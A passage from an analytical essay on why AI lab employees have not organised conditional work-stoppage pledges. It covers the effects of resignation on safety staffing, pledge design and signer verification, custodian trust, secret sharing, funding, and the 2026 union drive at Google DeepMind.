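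### Who would be left at the lab?

Benton writes that many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, and less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. A successful pledge could cause that replacement on a large scale by removing the lab's most cautious employees all at once.

Suppose 200 of the 240 employees willing to stop work at the hypothetical lab resign. That would leave 40 willing employees among the remaining 800, reducing their share from 24% to 5%. If the company later did something worse, nobody could gather another 200 signatures.

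The effect on safety research could be even larger. Suppose 60 of the lab's 100 safety researchers sign, along with 140 other employees.

| What the 200 signers do | Safety researchers at work | Others at work | Others per safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| Resign, and the lab leaves their posts empty | 40 | 760 | 19 |
| Come to work but do only safety research | 240 | 760 | About 3 |

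Mass resignation would remove 60% of the safety researchers but only 16% of the other staff, so the lab might slow down a little while becoming much less careful. If the same people switched to safety research, as the May 2026 pledge would allow, the lab would slow down by about as much and do far more safety work. Taking leave would have the same effect as resigning for the first three months, after which everyone could return if the company let them. The selection argument is therefore a much better reason to refuse the resignation contract than to refuse the May pledge.

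It also assumes that cautious employees make the company more careful by staying, and there is some evidence that they do. EconoTimes reports that the contributions OpenAI classified as safety and alignment work rose 77% between January and September, which the company linked partly to staff moving into safety and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. But Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the risks well and were still "locked in a race to get there first". Losing cautious employees does less harm if they had little effect on what the company did.

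### Does doubt explain the missing pledges?

Coxon told Time that some of his colleagues stayed because of a kind of fatalism. In the passage Bengio quotes, Coxon describes people who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. This is one former employee's impression, but it suggests that doubt that leaving would change anything is common inside the labs.

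Doubt that their actions will matter can explain why employees sign letters and not pledges, but only because stopping work is a much greater sacrifice. Someone certain that employees could change nothing would not sign letters either. Signing a letter usually requires so little sacrifice that even a small chance of influencing the government may be reason enough to do it. Going three months without pay is worthwhile only to someone much more confident of success.

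Doubt about impact also fits the two times lab staff tried to use the threat of leaving. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could hardly doubt that losing 97% of the staff would matter. Turner's decision against a mass resignation at Google DeepMind is the most direct evidence that such doubt kept anyone from proposing a pledge.

Individual resignations are harder to explain as a way of withholding labor, because one person leaving withholds very little. Some employees may hope to influence the public, as Coxon did, and others may not want to take part in something they think is wrong. Someone with the second motive has no reason to wait for 199 colleagues, since her part in the work is the same whether they stay or go. A conditional pledge appeals mainly to people who would stay if they had to act alone but think a large group could make a difference.

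Letters and resignations may also take the place of pledges. An employee who has signed a letter may feel she has done her share, and one who has resigned can no longer sign a pledge or recruit colleagues from inside. Too few people have resigned to leave a pledge short of signers, but Turner and Coxon cared enough to give up their jobs, and people like them are the most likely to start one.

A letter could instead make a pledge easier to start. The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on July 28 named 867 people an organizer could approach. Four months later, no pledge had become public, although many of those people did not want to stop work.

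Letters and resignations are also much faster than conditional pledges. Coxon announced his resignation on the day he left, and Benton published his own reasons that week. Someone who began collecting 200 signatures on the day of Coxon's posts would probably still have needed most of them when news coverage moved on.

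## Who could run a pledge that employees would trust?

Running a conditional pledge takes more work than running an open letter. Someone has to write the text, check that each signer works at the lab, keep the names secret for months, announce when the pledge takes effect, and help the people who then stop work. The organizers of a letter have little left to do once they publish it.

Cashman treats designing a pledge and holding the names as separate roles, though one person can fill both. Separating them makes sense at a lab because the organizer has to recruit colleagues, so management will probably find out who she is. If she doesn't have the list of names, nobody can get it by searching her laptop or threatening to fire her.

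### Writing the text

In Cashman's design, a signature gives permission to publish an exact statement under the signer's name. If the organizer rewrites a sentence after 80 people have signed, she has to ask all 80 for permission again. She would do better to test drafts on a few colleagues and settle the wording before collecting signatures.

She should also settle how names will appear. Mowshowitz records that an OpenAI employee known online as roon said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* with his real name, but that the organizers thought it would be cooler to list him as roon. That did him no harm, but if organizers published the real name of someone who had agreed only to a pseudonym, that signer could lose their job.

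Some employees may breach their contracts just by signing. When Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October, she published an employment agreement that bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. According to Steinhorn, Liguori found nothing as restrictive at any other frontier lab, and the company is now looking to amend these clauses. Until it does, an organizer there might leave criticism out of the pledge and have signers promise only to stop work if a certain condition is met. This version would be safer to sign, but it would tell the public less about why the signers stopped.

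### Proving that signers work at the lab

To check that a signer works at a lab, an organizer can ask for either a reply from a work email address or a photo of an employee badge. The email is better evidence, because companies normally close accounts when people leave, but it passes through the employer's servers. A badge photo avoids those servers, but it is easier to fake, may be out of date, and gives the custodian a picture of the signer's face.

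Work computers may be no safer than work email for organizing a pledge. In May 2026, Meta employees put up flyers in at least five US offices protesting a program that lets the company collect data on how staff use their computers, in order to train AI. More than 1,600 workers signed a petition against it (Bansal 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). Anyone organizing a pledge at Meta would be wise to use paper or personal phones.

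Signers could instead vouch for each other. If two people already on the list confirm that they work with a new signer, she doesn't have to send any documents. But two colleagues then know that she signed, and a pledge that spreads this way may never reach people outside a few groups of friends.

False signatures do more damage to a conditional pledge than to a public letter. Someone whose name is falsely added to a public letter can object as soon as she sees it, but she can't see a secret list. Suppose 120 people at the hypothetical lab have signed a pledge that needs 200 signatures, and someone who wants to expose them submits 80 forged ones. The custodian counts 200 and publishes the list, which exposes the 120 real signers in a group they had all considered too small to be safe. A custodian who checks signers carelessly therefore can't guarantee failure privacy, even if she never leaks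 a name.

### How much would a signer have to trust the custodian?

A custodian might be hacked, bribed or ordered by a court to hand over the names. The pledge itself could also be a trap, set up to collect names and leak them. Cashman considers this possibility and concludes that people need a minimum level of trust before they sign.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much. Let *h* be the chance that the custodian is honest and competent, *p* the chance that the pledge reaches its threshold, *v* what a successful pledge is worth to the signer, and *D* her expected loss if her name leaks. Ignoring any other costs, she should sign if

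*hpv > (1 − h)D*

which means that *h* has to be greater than *D*/(*pv* + *D*).

The employee in the earlier examples gains $50,000 from a successful pledge and has $3 million of unvested shares. The table shows how much she has to trust the custodian before signing.

| Chance that the pledge succeeds | If a leak would certainly get her fired | If a leak would get her fired one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
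| 10% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 92.3% |

Few people would be 99% sure that a stranger running a pledge website would keep their signature secret. Someone who signs an open letter under her own name doesn't need to trust anyone to keep a secret, which is one reason a pledge is harder to organize than a letter.

Hundreds of lab employees have already trusted organizers to keep their names secret by signing *We Will Not Be Divided* or *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously. If the organizers checked where the signers worked, they probably learned many of their names. The signers may have accepted this because a leak would have revealed only an opinion. They might be more careful with a promise to stop work, although the same organizers would start with a good record.

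### Can cryptography replace trust?

Cashman points out that the custodian can also be a cryptographic system that doesn't require signers to trust any single party. One way to build such a system is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in 1979. It splits the key to an encrypted list among several people so that none of them can read the list alone.

Suppose the key is the number 7. Software picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three custodians one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a slightly different kind of arithmetic.

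A lab pledge might give one share each to a law firm, a union and a university professor. A court order against the law firm would produce only a number that is useless on its own. Any two of the three could open the list early by working together, so the organizer should pick custodians whose interests are unlikely to align.

The software could even work without custodians if it used a more complicated curve that takes 200 points to determine. In principle, each signature could supply one point, and the list would become readable only when the 200th arrived. Nobody could open it early or refuse to open it. But forged signatures would count toward the 200 just as real ones would, so someone would still have to verify the signers' identities.

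Employees would also have to believe that the software works as promised. AI researchers are better able than most people to check this, and they could publish their findings. Even with encryption, though, a company could see which employees visit the pledge's website from the office network, which would give it a good idea of whom to monitor.

### Announcing the trigger and supporting the signers

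If a pledge depends only on the number of signatures, announcing that it has taken effect is simple. A custodian could still delay the announcement because she disagreed with the walkout or feared a lawsuit. IASEAI's members never got to vote in February because its officers didn't open the poll. An organizer can reduce the risk of delay by letting any one of several custodians make the announcement.

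Before publishing any names, the custodian could give everyone 48 hours to confirm, and publish only if at least 200 do. This protects people from walking out based on an outdated list. It also gives them a last chance to back out, and each extra message increases the risk that the company finds out.

If the pledge has a red line, its text could name a panel to decide whether the company has crossed it. Employees would then need to trust the panel's judgment, which is harder to check than a count of signatures.

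Once 200 people stop work, they may need lawyers, income and in some cases new visas. At the salary in the earlier examples, three months' pay for all 200 would be $20 million. Someone with a mortgage can't rely much on a donor's promise to find the money later, so the organizer should have the money in the bank before asking anyone to sign.

Nonprofits could offer jobs to foreign staff who resign. The writer who proposed the resignation contract saw an advantage in this, believing that the annual cap on H-1B visas doesn't apply to nonprofits. Only some nonprofits are exempt, though, and someone who already has an H-1B can usually change employers without being counted again. The jobs would also have to be real, and the writer thought that suddenly hiring so many expensive people could be catastrophic for the nonprofit.

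### Who could take this on?

| Candidate | Why employees might trust it | Why they might not | Legal risk | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers at the lab | Colleagues know them | They depend on the same employer | They could lose their jobs | Good at their own lab, poor elsewhere |
| Safety nonprofit | It shares many signers' worries | Its donors may own shares in a lab | A company could sue it or demand its records | Good among safety researchers |
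| Law firm | Lawyers have a duty to keep secrets | It may want the labs as clients | A court might order it to name the signers | Poor |
| Union | It has run strikes and kept membership lists before | It has other goals, such as better pay | It has to follow the rules on strikes | Improving in London, poor in the US |

Volunteers wrote the May 2026 proposal and the resignation contract, and the proposal's author could not lead the project. This is a common problem with volunteers, who can draft a letter over a weekend but may not be able to keep a list of signatories secure for two years.

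A safety nonprofit could pay people to run the pledge. It would have to be careful about its donors, particularly as Anthropic's staff begin to give away their shares. If a tenth of its budget came from people who would lose money in a walkout, some signers would wonder about its motives, and the donors might too.

A law firm is a better choice to hold one share of the key to the list of signers than to hold the whole list. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, but US courts generally don't protect a client's identity the way they protect her conversations with her lawyer, and a pledge needs to hide who signed.

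None of these candidates seems able to do every part of the job well. A reasonable arrangement might be for respected employees at each lab to write the text and recruit signers, a nonprofit to raise the money, and several outsiders to share the key. Setting this up would take a lot of work before anyone knew whether 20 people would sign.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Unions are the only candidate in the table that has already begun large-scale organizing at a frontier lab. In early May 2026, UK staff at Google DeepMind asked management to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. If Google agreed, the unions would represent about 1,000 people. The CWU reported that 98% of its members there had voted for the bid. Management had good reason not to treat that figure as settling the matter, because only union members could vote and the other staff had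 not been balloted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

The staff made four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military
- the return of Google's old promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for individuals to refuse to work on projects for moral reasons

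The campaign also included plans for protests and "research strikes", in which staff would refuse to work on core products such as Gemini. One researcher told Nolan that a union might win employees a say in ethics reviews or decisions about releasing models, or even a seat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The letter gave Google ten working days to recognize the unions or agree to mediated talks. On May 20 the company declined to recognize them voluntarily but offered to meet through Acas, a public body that mediates British workplace disputes. The CWU welcomed the offer, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

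A new law improved British unions' access to staff in the autumn by giving them a right to enter workplaces, but the organizer of a pledge has no such right. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including those at King's Cross in London.

As of December 1, the ballot of all London staff had not yet been held. Steinhorn reports that there are 1,200 of them and that the union needs more votes for than against. The organizers hope more than half will vote. If 601 people voted, 301 votes in favor could win the ballot for all 1,200.

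Two of the employees involved, who spoke to Steinhorn anonymously, had drawn some inspiration from a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no leader. Having no leader makes it harder for a company to pick out an organizer to fire or promote. A pledge could partly copy this approach, but employees may hesitate to give their names to a group whose leaders they can't identify.

Management first argued, with little success, that unions were undemocratic. It now argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company takes. British law gives this argument some support. An employer that has to recognize a union under the legal procedure must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to more. So winning the ballot would not by itself give DeepMind's staff a say over military work. The right to refuse projects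 may be their most realistic demand, because it concerns what an individual employee has to do.

Voting for a union requires less commitment at the start than signing a pledge. An employee who votes yes in London risks little, because the ballot is secret and she doesn't promise to strike. If she later has to decide whether to stop work, she will have a recognized union behind her. Someone who signs a pledge has to make her promise before there is any organization to support it.

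### Would a union work at the American labs?

Several people argued in 2026 that lab staff should organize while they still can. In May, Lovely called the DeepMind vote one of the biggest signs that AI employees were recognizing their power. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn they wanted a union before companies could claim AI had made researchers replaceable. Liguori thought the companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, though she didn't think one was close.

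Matt Bruenig, a labor lawyer, disagreed with most of the resignation contract proposal's original doubts about unions, and his detailed reply made its author more hopeful about them. A reader of the proposal added that union contracts already address many of lab employees' worries. Such a contract can require a good reason for any dismissal, set out what happens to people on visas, and let shares keep vesting during a strike. The union can also build up a strike fund.

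These terms would remove much of the risk of signing a pledge, since the chance of dismissal made up more than half of the expected cost in the unpaid leave example. But employees would get this protection only after winning recognition and negotiating a contract, which could take years. The reader who listed the terms mentioned talk that AI might start improving itself within nine months.

Many tech workers are not used to unions. Steinhorn cites US government figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to one, compared with 10% in other industries. She attributes this partly to good pay and stock options. Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike unions on principle. In the discussion of the resignation contract, one commenter leaned toward banning unions, arguing that workers who agree on a price for their labor are fixing prices.

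A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff in the United States seemed to care more about human extinction than about military contracts, but that concern about extinction might be enough to start a union movement there. The employee's impression, as someone at a rival company, was that Anthropic's staff were unusually devoted to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, although some were coming around to the idea of organizing.

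### Is the organizer really what is missing?

There is a good case that the lack of a trusted organizer has held back conditional pledges. The two most detailed plans never got as far as asking anyone to sign, and organizing a pledge is far more demanding than organizing an open letter.

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are also consistent with this, because nobody had to guard a secret list, and the company's executives and Microsoft did most of what an organizer would have had to do.

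Some people can now organize lab staff, but they have chosen to do other things. *Pacing the Frontier* reached more than a thousand employees at four companies, and unions have spent months talking to staff in London. Its organizers or the unions could have tried a pledge, or at least asked how many people would sign one.

The people and groups who could run a pledge may have had good reasons not to. *Pacing the Frontier* called for government action, and a union wants members and a contract. Senior researchers, who would be the most valuable organizers, already get results by speaking up. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of them challenging executives at OpenAI and other labs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say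 they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation, though OpenAI says its positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology.

An investor in OpenAI told Curi that the heads of AI companies have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, these researchers already have much of the leverage that threatening to resign would give them. Junior staff don't, so they might gain more from a pledge, but they are less able to organize one. Persuading a company not to make a donation is also much easier than persuading it not to train its next model.

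Low demand and the lack of an organizer can easily cause each other. After thinking about unvested stock options, one reader of the resignation contract decided that organizing lab employees was less valuable than it had seemed. If everyone who could organize a pledge reasons this way, nobody offers one or learns whether employees would have signed it.

A trusted person at one lab could test whether a better organizer would help without first collecting 200 signatures. They could show 50 colleagues a finished text, with the custodians named and the money in place, and ask each of them privately whether they would sign. If 20 said yes, that would be a strong reason to look for an organizer. If only one did, a better organizer probably wouldn't help much.
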